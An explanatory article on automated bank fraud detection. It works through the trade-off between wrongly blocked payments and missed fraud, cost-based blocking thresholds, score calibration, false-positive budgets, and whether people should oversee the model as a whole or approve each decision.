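# How the trade-off between false positives and missed cases shapes oversight of automated decisions

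## Automated fraud decisions, their two errors and the people who oversee them

Automated fraud control uses software to decide whether a payment, an account or a benefit claim is fraudulent and what to do about it, without a person approving each case. Banks use it on a large scale. According to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), customers made an average of 901 million transactions a day with Visa-branded cards in the 2025 financial year, and each request to pay needs an answer while the customer waits.

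An automated fraud system can block a genuine payment, which is a false positive or wrong block, or let a fraudulent payment through, which is a missed case. With a given model, a bank can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Somebody at the bank has to choose the balance, and the choice affects how many honest customers the bank turns away, how much money thieves take and how many alerts its fraud staff receive.

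### From the tap to the bank's answer

When a customer taps a card on a shop's reader, the system first checks whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit cover the amount, and whether the PIN is correct, if the customer entered one. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists these simple checks as the first of five layers of control. A request that fails any of them does not proceed to the next layer.

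Most contactless card payments, or taps, need no PIN. In the UK the usual limit is £100 for a single tap, and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says customers are also asked for a PIN after a certain number of taps or a certain total spend, at most £300. That request is a challenge, an extra check before the payment goes through. Since March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, has let banks with strong fraud controls set their own limits. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that the large high street banks said they would keep the £100 cap for now. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising the regulator's guidance, says that a bank deciding whether a tap is low risk may consider the customer's usual spending and location, the amount, and the number of taps since the last full check.

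The request then travels from the shop's bank through a card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it. The network can add a risk score on the way. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* (2024), a sales guide for banks, describes a score from 001 (safest) to 998 (riskiest) that arrives in the authorisation message with a code for the reason. The customer's bank can use this score alone or alongside its own fraud systems, and can write its own rules around it. The score ranks payments by risk but is not a percentage, so a bank has to check its past payments to learn what share of those scored 700 or 900 were fraudulent.

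Visa (2024) claims that its own scoring product uses more than 500 attributes and two years of account history, but gives little detail. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), which uses 200,000 synthetic card records, is more specific. Its model's fourteen inputs capture the timing of the payment, the pace of recent activity, the age of the account, how much of the credit line the customer has used, whether the card was physically present, whether the security code matched, and how much fraud the merchant and similar merchants have had. A computer can calculate each input in under a millisecond.

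A payment has to be approved or declined while the customer is at the till, which is too fast for a member of staff to review it first. Mastercard advertises decisions in under 125 milliseconds, and its press release in FF News, *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen AI*, gives under 50 milliseconds for a newer version. These are a vendor's figures, but the networks do enforce deadlines. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if the customer's bank doesn't answer a request in time, the network or another provider answers for it, which is called "stand-in processing". The bank remains liable for whatever the stand-in service approves. On Maestro and cash-machine transactions, a bank falls below the performance standard if more than 2% fail because of outages, malfunctions or timeouts for two months in a row, and it may then have to pay a penalty starting at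 $15,000.

Some banks authorise a payment before scoring it. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes a design in which only the card checks and a set of blocking rules run before authorisation. The model scores authorised payments shortly afterwards, and a high score can lead to a block on the card. The first fraudulent payment therefore goes through, and the block can only prevent later ones. A false positive disrupts an honest customer's later purchases rather than the one that raised the score.

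### What a bank can do with a score

The simplest way for a bank to use a score is to set one threshold, act against every payment at or above it, and approve the rest. Many designs use two thresholds. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) proposes a framework that approves payments scoring below the lower threshold, declines those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to review. Each bank decides where to place its thresholds.

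"Review" covers several responses. The bank may challenge the customer by, for example, asking for confirmation in its app. It may place a hold, which temporarily stops the payment or sets the money aside while a person or system checks it. A hold suits a bank transfer or an online order better than a supermarket purchase, where people are queuing. A decline refuses one payment but leaves the account working. A freeze, the most severe response, stops the whole account and cuts the customer off from the money in it.

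The threshold can vary with the amount. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system Amazon uses that combines several risk scores for each order, then either passes the order or sends it to human investigators. The cut-off score depends on the price of the goods and on what each kind of error costs the company. For simplicity, the arithmetic below uses one threshold and one action, a block.

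### Counting the two errors

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, so the base rate (the share of payments that are fraudulent) is 0.1%. The bank has one model and is choosing between two thresholds for blocking a payment. Threshold B is lower than threshold A, so it blocks more payments.

| Invented bank, one day | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
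| Frauds caught | 700 | 850 |
| Missed cases | 300 | 150 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| All blocks | 2,698 | 10,840 |
| Recall | 70% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Precision | 26% | 8% |

At threshold A, recall, the share of fraudulent payments that the system catches, is 700 of 1,000. The false positive rate, the share of genuine payments that it blocks, is 1,998 of 999,000. Precision, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, is 700 of 2,698.

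People often confuse the last two measures, and the gap between them is wide. At threshold A the bank blocks only one genuine payment in 500, yet about three of every four blocks are wrong. The reason is the base rate. For each fraudulent payment there are 999 genuine ones, so a tiny share of the genuine payments outnumbers a large share of the fraudulent ones. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

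At threshold A, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent is 0.0007 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.001998), or 26%. A manager who reports that the bank wrongly blocks 0.2% of genuine payments and a complaints handler who finds that most blocked payments were genuine can therefore both be right about the same day's payments.

Precision therefore depends on how common fraud is as well as on the quality of the model. The synthetic records in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* have a base rate of 1.83%. At that rate, with the same recall and false positive rate, the invented bank's precision would be 87%. If fraud at the bank instead fell from 1,000 payments a day to 500, precision at threshold A would drop to about 15%, even with the same model. Comparing the precision of two banks, or of one bank in two years, means little without the base rates.

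Real base rates are hard to work out from public figures. Retail Systems reports UK contactless fraud of 1.2p for every £100 spent, which is a share of the money spent, not the number of payments. The invented bank's 0.1% is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Moving from threshold A to threshold B catches another 150 frauds and blocks another 7,992 genuine payments, about 53 for each extra fraud caught. The average at threshold B is fewer than 12 genuine payments blocked per fraud caught, because it includes the 700 easier frauds that the bank would have caught at threshold A. Someone deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the figure of 53. Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

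Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. At threshold A the bank makes 2,298 mistakes a day, so it gets 99.77% of payments right. If it approved everything, it would make only 1,000 mistakes and score 99.9%, but it would catch no fraud. Percentages also obscure the number of errors. At threshold A, blocking 0.2% of genuine payments means roughly 729,000 wrong blocks a year. Unlike real banks, the invented bank knows which blocked payments were genuine.

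### Learned models, fixed rules and data matches

"The algorithm" that blocks a payment can be any of several mechanisms. A learned model is a statistical model that a bank trains on past payments labelled genuine or fraudulent, and it combines many inputs into a score. A fixed rule is an if-then instruction that a person wrote. One example in the Fraud Detection Handbook assigns a fraud score of 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent. Other rules block payments without scoring them.

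Rules are quick and staff can read them, but they can be crude. *AI fraud detection in banking*, an explainer by Flinders, Smalley and Schneider from IBM, which sells such models, gives the example of an account whose owner has never withdrawn more than $100. A rigid rule may well block the first attempt to withdraw $200, though the customer may just need the cash. Learned models can weigh that withdrawal against other evidence. But investigators cannot correct a single line of a learned model, as they can with a rule. Instead, they can supply new labels for retraining, move the threshold or add a rule around the model.

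O'Reilly's *Fraud Prevention Evaluation and Investment* says that most fraud departments now run hybrid systems, but warns that companies use "hybrid" to mean very different things. Two commercial products for merchants show how much these systems vary. The 2025 survey *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* describes Visa's CyberSource Decision Manager as a blend of learned models and rules, with thresholds that adjust as fraud changes. It describes Authorize.Net's suite as thirteen configurable filters that rely mainly on rules.

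In a data match, software compares two sets of records, such as the income a benefit claimant declared and the income an employer reported, and treats a discrepancy as a sign of fraud. There may be no score, and the nearest thing to a threshold is the size of the discrepancy that triggers action. Recall, precision and the false positive rate still apply, because a match can wrongly flag an honest claimant or miss a dishonest one. Some documented failures of automated fraud control involved fixed rules or data matches. These cases are good evidence of what happens when an organisation acts on a weak signal without checking it, but much poorer evidence of how reliable learned models are.

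### Three forms of oversight

Under per-decision approval, a person must agree before each decision takes effect. Amazon comes close to this for suspicious orders, which it sends to an investigator, while the orders that pass go through without one. A retailer can do this because it can delay a shipment. Investigators in such a system see only flagged orders, so they can correct false positives but will never find missed cases among the orders that passed.

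Another arrangement lets the system act while a person watches and can intervene. An analyst might monitor a queue of held transfers, release one that looks genuine, or suspend a rule that has suddenly started stopping every payment to a particular airline. This works only if the analyst has the authority to intervene and enough time to do so before most of the harm is done.

Under system-level oversight, people set the model's limits, monitor its results and can change or stop it, but they review individual cases only afterwards. Mastercard offers banks weekly monitoring of its scoring model and quarterly reviews of performance and governance. Limits can also come from outside the bank. The general rule in Mastercard's network handbook requires banks to approve at least 70% of cash-machine requests on its credit cards, and separate caps apply to particular reasons for refusal, such as 13%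 for an invalid PIN and 10% for insufficient funds. These controls apply to totals and do not protect any particular cardholder.

Investigators do most of the review afterwards. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes how they read the alerts, phone cardholders and label each payment genuine or fraudulent. The system is then trained on those labels. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and they may start to ignore alerts when too many prove false. The threshold therefore determines their workload. If each investigator at the invented bank could clear 100 alerts a day, the bank would need about 27 investigators at threshold A and about 108 at threshold B. At threshold B, about 92 of each investigator's 100 alerts would concern honest customers.

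The common labels for the three forms are human in the loop (a person approves each decision), human on the loop (a person monitors and can intervene) and human out of the loop (no person takes part as the decision is made). Authors use them inconsistently. Some call a system "in the loop" if a person appears anywhere in the process, which would include an investigator who phones the customer the day after the card stopped working. Some reserve "out of the loop" for systems that nobody supervises, while others apply it even when a bank reviews its model every week and could switch it off. A more useful distinction is what a given person can change, and whether the change comes before or after the customer loses access to the money. This can differ from step to step within one bank. Software may decline a payment and freeze the account on its own. FICO's *Understanding Fraud Detection to Safeguard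 Financial Services in an Ever-Changing Threat Landscape* describes a process in which an analyst then investigates and decides whether to unblock the account.

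## How the cost of each error sets the blocking threshold

A bank can calculate its threshold if it knows what each kind of error costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the method that much later work on fraud follows. In each case, the decision-maker finds the expected cost of each possible action by multiplying the cost of an error by its probability, then picks the action with the lower expected cost.

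### The threshold formula

Suppose a payment has probability p of being fraudulent. If the bank blocks it, the block is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the bank approves it, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed case. Blocking is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

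block when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose wrongly blocking a payment costs a bank £20. If the bank would lose £80 by approving a fraudulent payment, the blocking threshold is a fraud probability of 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20%. At 20%, blocking and approving both have an expected cost of £16. If the bank would lose £1,980, the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 1,980), or 1%, so it should block the larger payment even when it is 98% sure that the payment is genuine.

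Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) gives the same rule in odds, approving while p ÷ (1 − p) is below C_FP ÷ C_FN. The two versions are easy to confuse. If a miss costs five times as much as a wrong block, the threshold is odds of 1 to 5, which is a probability of 1/6. A code comment in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives this threshold as 1/5.

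This short formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but a bank also spends money when it stops a real fraud. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assigns the same fixed cost to every flagged payment, because someone has to investigate it and contact the cardholder whether or not it is fraudulent. It sets the cost of a missed fraud at the full amount of the payment. Under Elkan's general formula, which has a cost for each of the four outcomes, the threshold is then the fixed cost divided by the payment amount. With a fixed cost of €10, the threshold for a €1,000 payment is 1%. If that payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, approving it costs €100 on average and flagging it costs €10. For a payment under €10, the threshold is above 100%, so the bank should never flag it.

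Elkan's own card example includes the bank's income. The bank earns 2% on each genuine payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the blocking threshold is a fraud probability of about 15% for a $100 payment and 3% for a $2,000 payment. It never falls below about 2%, because the bank's income from a genuine payment also grows with the amount.

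Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If a bank includes a lost £2 commission in the cost of a wrong block, and also credits itself with £2 for each genuine payment it approves, it counts the same £2 twice and its threshold will be too high.

### Why the score has to be calibrated

The formula compares a ratio of costs with a probability, so the model's score has to be calibrated, meaning that 10% of the payments scored 10% are fraudulent. If a score only ranks payments by risk, as Mastercard's does, the bank must first convert it into a probability. Suppose the bank applies its 1% threshold to payments of £1,980, but only 0.1% of those that its model scores at 1% are fraudulent. The bank would block these payments at an average cost of £19.98 each, although approving them would cost an average of only £1.98 each.

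Models often lose their calibration in training. Fraud is so rare that developers may give fraudulent examples extra weight, or duplicate them until they make up half of the training data. The model then overestimates the probability of fraud. Elkan proves a theorem for adjusting its output to the real base rate. If a model trained on half-fraudulent data gives a payment a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and the real base rate is 0.1%, the corrected probability is about 0.9%. Elkan recommends training on the original data and applying the cost-based threshold afterwards.

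*From Prediction to Decision* (Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a bank ignores that advice. The researchers, who work at U.S. Bank, used 24.4 million synthetic card payments, of which about 0.11% were fraudulent. They scored each method by the value it produced per 1,000 payments, in units that rise with the amount at stake. Approving everything scored 0.19, and perfect foresight would have scored 1.58. An ordinary model with a threshold that depended on the payment amount scored 1.17 and blocked 0.12% of payments. When the researchers gave frauds extra weight in training, the model blocked 2.4% of payments and scored −0.76, worse than approving everything. Another common adjustment, which concentrates training on difficult cases, blocked 31% of payments and scored −28.8.

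Both altered models ranked payments by risk slightly better than the ordinary one did, but their poor calibration caused the harm. A bank might be able to repair much of this harm by recalibrating the scores before using them, though Golgoon and colleagues report recalibration results only for the ordinary model.

The usual repair is to compare past scores with what turned out to be fraud. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* suggests Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to the scores and outcomes, or isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps. It also recommends checking the result over rolling periods, since fraud changes and an old calibration may become inaccurate. Neither method can correct the order when the model has ranked a safer payment above a riskier one. In the U.S. Bank experiment, the best recalibration raised the score from 1.17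 to 1.20. Retraining the model to maximise the value of its decisions raised it to 1.26 because the retrained model ranked the payments better, even though it was less well calibrated. The retraining was worth about $12 per 1,000 payments.

A bank with uncalibrated scores can instead try every possible threshold on past payments and keep the one with the lowest total cost. In scikit-learn's loan application example, this cut the cost of errors from 232 units to 134 without changing how the model ranked applicants. Biao (2025) did the same for card fraud in *SecureBank*, assuming that a miss costs 50 times as much as a wrong block. For a calibrated score, the formula would put the threshold at 1/51, or about 2%. The search put it at 0.9991 because the model was trained on reweighted data and its scores ran high. Biao points out that a score of 0.9991 does not mean a 99.91% chance of fraud.

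Searching for a threshold works well when the bank uses the same one for every payment. If the threshold varies with the amount, the bank needs either an accurate estimate of each payment's probability of fraud or a separate search for each range of amounts. It may have too few frauds in each range to search reliably.

### The break-even point for the invented bank

If the invented bank moves from threshold A to threshold B, it blocks 53.3 more genuine payments for each extra fraud it catches. The move therefore saves money only if a missed fraud costs more than about 53 times as much as a wrong block. If each wrong block costs £20, a missed fraud would have to cost more than about £1,066.

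| Cost of one missed fraud | Approve everything | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £50,000 | £54,960 | £207,300 |
| £500 | £500,000 | £189,960 | £274,800 |
| £2,000 | £2,000,000 | £639,960 | £499,800 |

The table gives the total cost of errors for one day. When a missed fraud costs £50, the bank would lose less by switching the model off, because threshold A blocks almost three genuine payments for every fraud it catches. Threshold A is the cheapest of the three policies when a missed fraud costs between about £57 and £1,066.

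The formula gives the same answer. Of the 8,142 payments with scores between the two thresholds, 150 (1.84%) are fraudulent, and a cost ratio of 53.3 to 1 gives a threshold of 1.84%. But that fraud rate is an average. Payments just below threshold A are riskier than those just above threshold B, so a threshold between them may be cheaper than either.

The bank could do better still by letting the threshold depend on the amount at risk. Suppose two payments from this group each have a 1.84% chance of being fraudulent. If one puts £80 at risk, its threshold is 20%, so the bank should approve it, but if the other puts £1,980 at risk, its threshold is 1%, so the bank should block it. Applying threshold B to every payment would block both.

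### FraudFox and expensive orders

Amazon's FraudFox, which passes orders or sends them to human investigators, uses an amount-dependent threshold of this kind. Butler and colleagues derive it from four quantities. One is the cost of an investigation, c. Another is the cost of customer friction, f, which is the future business Amazon loses, or the coupon it gives away, when it investigates an honest customer. The others are the profit margin, m, and the share of the price that Amazon loses when it misses a fraud, d, which is usually 1 − m. An order with price v should pass if its probability of fraud is below:

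(c + f + v × m) ÷ (v × (m + d) + f)

A simpler method would be to investigate every order whose expected loss (price multiplied by score) exceeds a fixed figure. Butler and colleagues call this "straightforward (but wrong)". They argue that it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest customers who buy expensive things.

Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation costs $5, friction costs $20 and the margin is 10%. The FraudFox threshold is then 43% for a $50 order, 14% for a $500 order and 10.5% for a $5,000 order, and it never falls below 10%. If Amazon instead investigated any order with an expected loss above $25, the thresholds for the same orders would be 50%, 5% and 0.5%. FraudFox would therefore pass a $5,000 order with a 2% chance of being fraudulent, while the $25 rule would send it to an investigator.

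Much of this gap arises because the FraudFox formula counts no margin on an honest order that Amazon investigates, as if the investigation always ended the sale. In fact, Amazon keeps the $500 margin if investigators clear the order and it ships. Adding that margin back lowers the threshold for the $5,000 order to about 0.6%, close to the simpler method's figure. The case against multiplying price by score is therefore strong when an investigation drives the buyer away, but weak when it only delays the order a little.

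Butler and colleagues say that FraudFox is in production and show a chart in which losses from missed fraud fall after its introduction, but they give no amounts. They also do not report how many honest customers were investigated before and after, so readers cannot tell whether Amazon improved the trade-off or just investigated more orders. Their other test uses synthetic data. It combines two risk scores, one nearly perfect and one nearly random, and swaps their quality partway through. Errors jump at the swap and stay high if the weights on the two scores are fixed. FraudFox recovers, and does so faster when it gives old data less weight. This is good evidence that the system can adapt to a sudden change, but it does not test whether the cost figures are right.

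### Fixing a budget for wrong blocks

FraudFox also lets managers choose settings to fit limits such as staffing. It calculates in advance a group of settings that no alternative beats on both the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation. If Amazon has fewer investigators next month, managers can switch to another setting in the group.

A bank can also set the threshold without estimating the cost of a wrong block, by using a false-positive budget. It decides what share of genuine payments it is willing to block, then sets the threshold as low as that budget allows, to catch as much fraud as possible. For the invented bank, a budget of 0.2% gives threshold A and a budget of 1% gives threshold B.

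In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, Bourla (2026) tested a system that looks for fraud in anonymised payment data. The system keeps resetting its threshold from recent scores to keep the false positive rate, the share of genuine payments wrongly blocked, near a budget of 0.15%. In a test on 118,108 online payments, of which 4,064 were fraudulent, it caught 1,141 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 genuine payments, a false positive rate of 0.167%, slightly over budget. Precision was 86%, but recall was only 28%.

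A budget is easy to explain and audit, and it protects honest customers from a bank that keeps lowering its threshold. However, it does not reflect what fraud costs. If the average fraud at the invented bank doubled in size, the threshold that minimised total cost would fall, but a threshold set by the budget would not change. The budget also implies a cost ratio. For example, a manager who raises the invented bank's budget from 0.2% to 1% is accepting 53 wrong blocks for each extra fraud caught.

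Bourla also calculated total cost, and the two methods gave very different results. The cost function counts each wrong block as 13 times as bad as a missed fraud. The system at its 0.15% budget has a total cost of 5,393 units, compared with 4,064 for flagging nothing. The threshold that minimised cost on earlier data flagged only 241 of the test payments, 230 of them fraudulent, for a total cost of 3,977. At that threshold, the system misses 94% of the fraud and reduces the total cost by only 2% compared with flagging nothing.

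Compared with this stricter setting, the 0.15% budget catches 911 more frauds and wrongly flags 179 more genuine payments, or about five extra frauds caught per extra wrong block. It is the better choice only if a wrong block is less than about five times as bad as a missed fraud, so anyone who accepts the weight of 13 should reject it.

### Fifty to one against misses, or thirteen to one against wrong blocks

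Biao treats missing a fraud as worse than blocking a genuine payment, and Bourla does the reverse. If the score is calibrated, Biao's ratio implies blocking a payment once its chance of fraud passes 2%, and Bourla's implies waiting until it passes 93%. In Biao's test of 56,962 payments, the system missed 23 of the 99 frauds and blocked 31 genuine payments. The table applies both weightings to both sets of results.

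| Total cost of errors | A miss counts 50, a wrong block 1 | A miss counts 1, a wrong block 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Biao's system | 1,181 | 426 |
| Biao's data, approve everything | 4,950 | 99 |
| Bourla's system at its 0.15% budget | 146,340 | 5,393 |
| Bourla's data, approve everything | 203,200 | 4,064 |

Both systems are worth having under Biao's weighting, but both do more harm than good under Bourla's, where Biao's system produces more than four times as much weighted error as approving everything. Each system's performance is the same under both weightings, so the verdict changes only because the weights do.

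Neither ratio has much evidence behind it. Biao calls 50 to 1 an experimental assumption and says that each bank should replace it with its own estimate. Bourla attributes the 13 to a 2024 report from the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, and argues that a wrongly refused customer may take years of future business elsewhere. That could happen to an online shop whose customers can buy the same thing from a competitor, but it is less plausible for a bank whose customer only has to tap a card twice. Both weightings also ignore the amount of each transaction, so Bourla's treats one refused small purchase as worse than twelve large thefts.

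Part of the disagreement is about what happens after a payment is flagged. Karthikeyan, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework*, assume that misses cost far more than false alarms because an extra check usually clears a false alarm, though they give no ratio. Bourla has in mind a customer whom the shop turns away. Both could be right about the action they describe, so a bank should not use a ratio estimated for a quick confirmation to decide when to refuse payments.

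### When the costs are guesses

This arithmetic depends on costs that the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* section describes as hard to estimate. A missed fraud can lead to more fraud on the same card, a wrong block inconveniences the customer and wastes investigators' time, and either can hurt the bank's reputation. Teaching examples therefore use different figures. Elkan sets the cost of refusing a genuine payment at $20, the scikit-learn tutorial uses €5, and another software tutorial, Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, uses 10 units of currency. With a possible loss of 1,000, those figures give thresholds from 0.5% to 2% under the short formula.

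One way to handle uncertain costs is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different costs to see whether the decision changes, and often it does not. The invented bank should choose threshold A over the other two policies at any cost ratio between about 3 and 53. If its managers think the true ratio is between 10 and 40, they do not need a more precise estimate. If they think it is between 30 and 100, they need to settle whether it is above or below about 53.

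Golgoon and colleagues varied the cost of a wrong block from a quarter of their original figure to eight times that figure. Their retrained model beat the ordinary one at every cost, although its score fell from 1.28 to 1.09 as wrong blocks became more expensive. This supports the choice of model much more than the choice of threshold, because the researchers recalculated the best threshold for each cost. A bank that misjudged the cost would keep using the wrong threshold, and the experiment does not measure the resulting loss. The range tested was also limited, since for the largest payments a wrong block still cost less than a missed fraud even at eight times the original figure. The test therefore did not come close to covering Bourla's view.

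A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the formula adds up costs as if one person paid them all, when the bank, the shop and the customer pay different shares. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes studies that count a missed fraud as the amount of the payment and a wrong block as the cost of contacting the cardholder. These costs leave out the customer's trouble. FraudFox's friction cost is broader, but it counts a customer's annoyance only to the extent that Amazon loses money from it. If a blocked card makes a customer miss a train but the customer stays with the bank, the bank loses almost nothing.

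Suppose a wrong block costs the bank £5 for a phone call and the customer £45 in trouble, while a missed fraud costs the bank £495. If the bank counts only its own costs, it will block any payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud, but counting the customer's costs as well would raise that threshold to about 9%. Between those two thresholds, the bank gains by blocking a payment, but the customer loses more than the bank gains. If the law instead leaves the fraud loss with the customer, the bank blocks too few payments.

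Sensitivity analysis does not solve this problem, because a bank that varies its own costs still leaves out everyone else's. A false-positive budget helps more, since it limits wrong blocks without requiring anyone to put a monetary value on the customer's trouble. But someone still has to choose the budget. It also treats a blocked rent payment and a blocked sandwich purchase as equal, and it does not control who gets blocked. The bank in the invented example could stay within its 0.2% budget while repeatedly blocking the same few thousand frequent travellers. Separate budgets for different groups of customers would expose that pattern, though someone would have to decide how much fraud to let through for each group.

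### Who should set the ratio

A model can estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent, but the number of honest customers a bank may turn away to stop one theft is a policy choice. Probabl recommends that data scientists agree the costs of errors with "business stakeholders", which is better than leaving data scientists to guess alone. However, those stakeholders may consider only the effects on the bank. A head of fraud whose targets cover only fraud losses has an incentive to play down the harm of blocking legitimate payments.

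Senior managers who answer for both fraud losses and the treatment of customers should set the ratio, using evidence from the complaints team as well as the fraud team. Data scientists can give them the most important figure, the number of extra wrong blocks for each extra fraud caught, and the managers can record the highest number they will accept and why. Where customers bear losses that the bank does not, even well-informed managers have a conflict of interest, so there is a good case for a regulator to set an outer limit or require banks to count those losses.

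Keeping the software's default threshold is still a choice about the cost of each error. Elkan notes that standard classifiers in effect use a threshold of 0.5. If the score is calibrated, this threshold treats blocking a legitimate payment and missing a fraud as equally costly, whatever the size of the payment.

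## The argument for overseeing the model instead of approving each decision

Once managers have set the ratio of costs, software applies it to every payment. A bank could still require a person to agree to each block before it takes effect. The case for overseeing the model as a whole instead rests on five premises:

1. The decisions are too many and too fast for people to make.
2. A person with the same information would not decide better.
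3. The bank can count the model's errors in aggregate.
4. A wrong block does little harm, and the bank soon corrects it.
5. Someone with authority watches the results and can change or stop the model.

The argument fails wherever a premise fails. It may hold for a declined contactless payment in a supermarket and fail for a frozen account at the same bank, even if the same score led to both. Errors are hard to count when no one can see whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent. Some wrong blocks do serious harm, and a manager who is in charge on paper may be unable to stop the model. But the premises about volume and human judgement come first, because if people could approve every decision quickly and well, there would be little reason to let software act alone.

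### How many people approval would take

If analysts at the invented bank spent one minute on each of its 1,000,000 daily payments, the bank would need about 2,080 of them working eight-hour days without a break. Almost 700 payments arrive in an average minute, so about 700 analysts would have to be on duty at all times, and more at busy times. Every customer would also wait at least a minute at the till.

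PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, describes the same problem at Grab, a ride-hailing company. Grab matches drivers to more than 5,000 trips a minute, about seven times the invented bank's rate. It concluded that people could not review the matches and left them to software. It also did so because a poor match rarely hurts anyone. This second reason matters because decisions can be too numerous for people to approve each one and still be unsafe to automate.

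The premise is much weaker for payments the model flags. At ten minutes per flagged payment, the invented bank needs about 56 analysts at threshold A and 226 at threshold B. (The earlier figures of 27 and 108 assumed just under five minutes each.) Moving from A to B requires 170 more analysts to catch at most 150 more frauds a day, so each extra fraud takes more than a full day of an analyst's work.

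If the bank lowers the threshold to B but keeps its 56 analysts, each flagged payment gets about two and a half minutes of review instead of ten. A person still approves each block, but the review is much less thorough. A bank that wants to keep approving each decision individually has to set the threshold and the staffing together.

Speed is also an obstacle to human review, but mainly for purchases at the till. A large bank transfer can often wait ten minutes for an analyst, and an application to open an account can usually wait a day. If a bank says people could not review its blocks on these slower decisions, it may only mean that it has chosen not to pay for the review.

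### A reviewer with the same information

If the bank did hire 2,080 analysts and they wrongly rejected 10% of genuine payments, they would block 99,900 genuine payments a day, 50 times as many as the model blocks at threshold A. To match the model, they would have to wrongly reject no more than one genuine payment in 500. Few people could stay that accurate for a whole shift, at one payment a minute, when 999 of every 1,000 payments are genuine.

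An error rate that would be far too high for screening every payment can be good enough if the same analysts review only the payments the model has flagged. At threshold A, these are 1,998 genuine payments and 700 frauds. If the analysts wrongly reject 10% of the genuine payments and recognise 90% of the frauds, about 200 genuine payments stay blocked instead of 1,998, but 70 frauds that the model would have stopped get through.

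However, the 10% is optimistic here, because the genuine payments that the model flags are the ones that most resemble fraud, such as a large purchase abroad from a new phone. An analyst who looks at the same data will probably find the same payments suspicious for the same reasons. If a calibrated score captured all the information in the data, nobody working from those data alone could do better on average. Real models fall short of that, so a person may sometimes notice a pattern that the model has missed. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

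### What research on reviewers shows

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise, and it separates how well a person can tell the two apart from how much evidence the person needs before reporting a signal. That second factor is a threshold, so human reviewers face the same trade-off as the model. An analyst who starts rejecting payments on weaker evidence will catch more fraud and block more honest customers, without getting any better at telling them apart.

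*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists several things that stop people from noticing a problem, including badly designed screens, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. A bank can address each of these, whereas telling analysts to "be more careful" may only move their threshold.

Frequent false alarms can also change how much evidence an analyst requires. An analyst at threshold B who learns that more than nine alerts in ten are false has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before rejecting a payment. This is partly a sensible response to the base rate, but the analyst will then release some frauds that would have stood out in a shorter queue, and fatigue can make this worse.

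The evidence on fatigue is weaker than is often assumed. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, cite qualitative and survey research that links large volumes of alerts and frequent false alarms to poorer attention and less consistent decisions among analysts who watch computer networks for attacks. Their own test has no human participants. One simulated analyst investigates any alert with a score of at least 50%, and another, representing a person misled by a badly designed display, investigates only at 70% or above. The second analyst misses more attacks, but raising the threshold on the same scores can never reduce the number missed. The simulation also assumes that a bad display makes people wait for higher scores, which it would need to show.

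Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output when it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews research from several disciplines and reports that some people rely on a system too much and miss its errors, while others trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs. Training reviewers and showing them how confident the system is have helped in some studies but not consistently. The review also notes the irony that organisations often adopt such systems to improve on human judgement, then appoint the same people to check the results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that, over the longer term, people who make the final decision with a system's help may lose track of what is going on, and their skills may decline.

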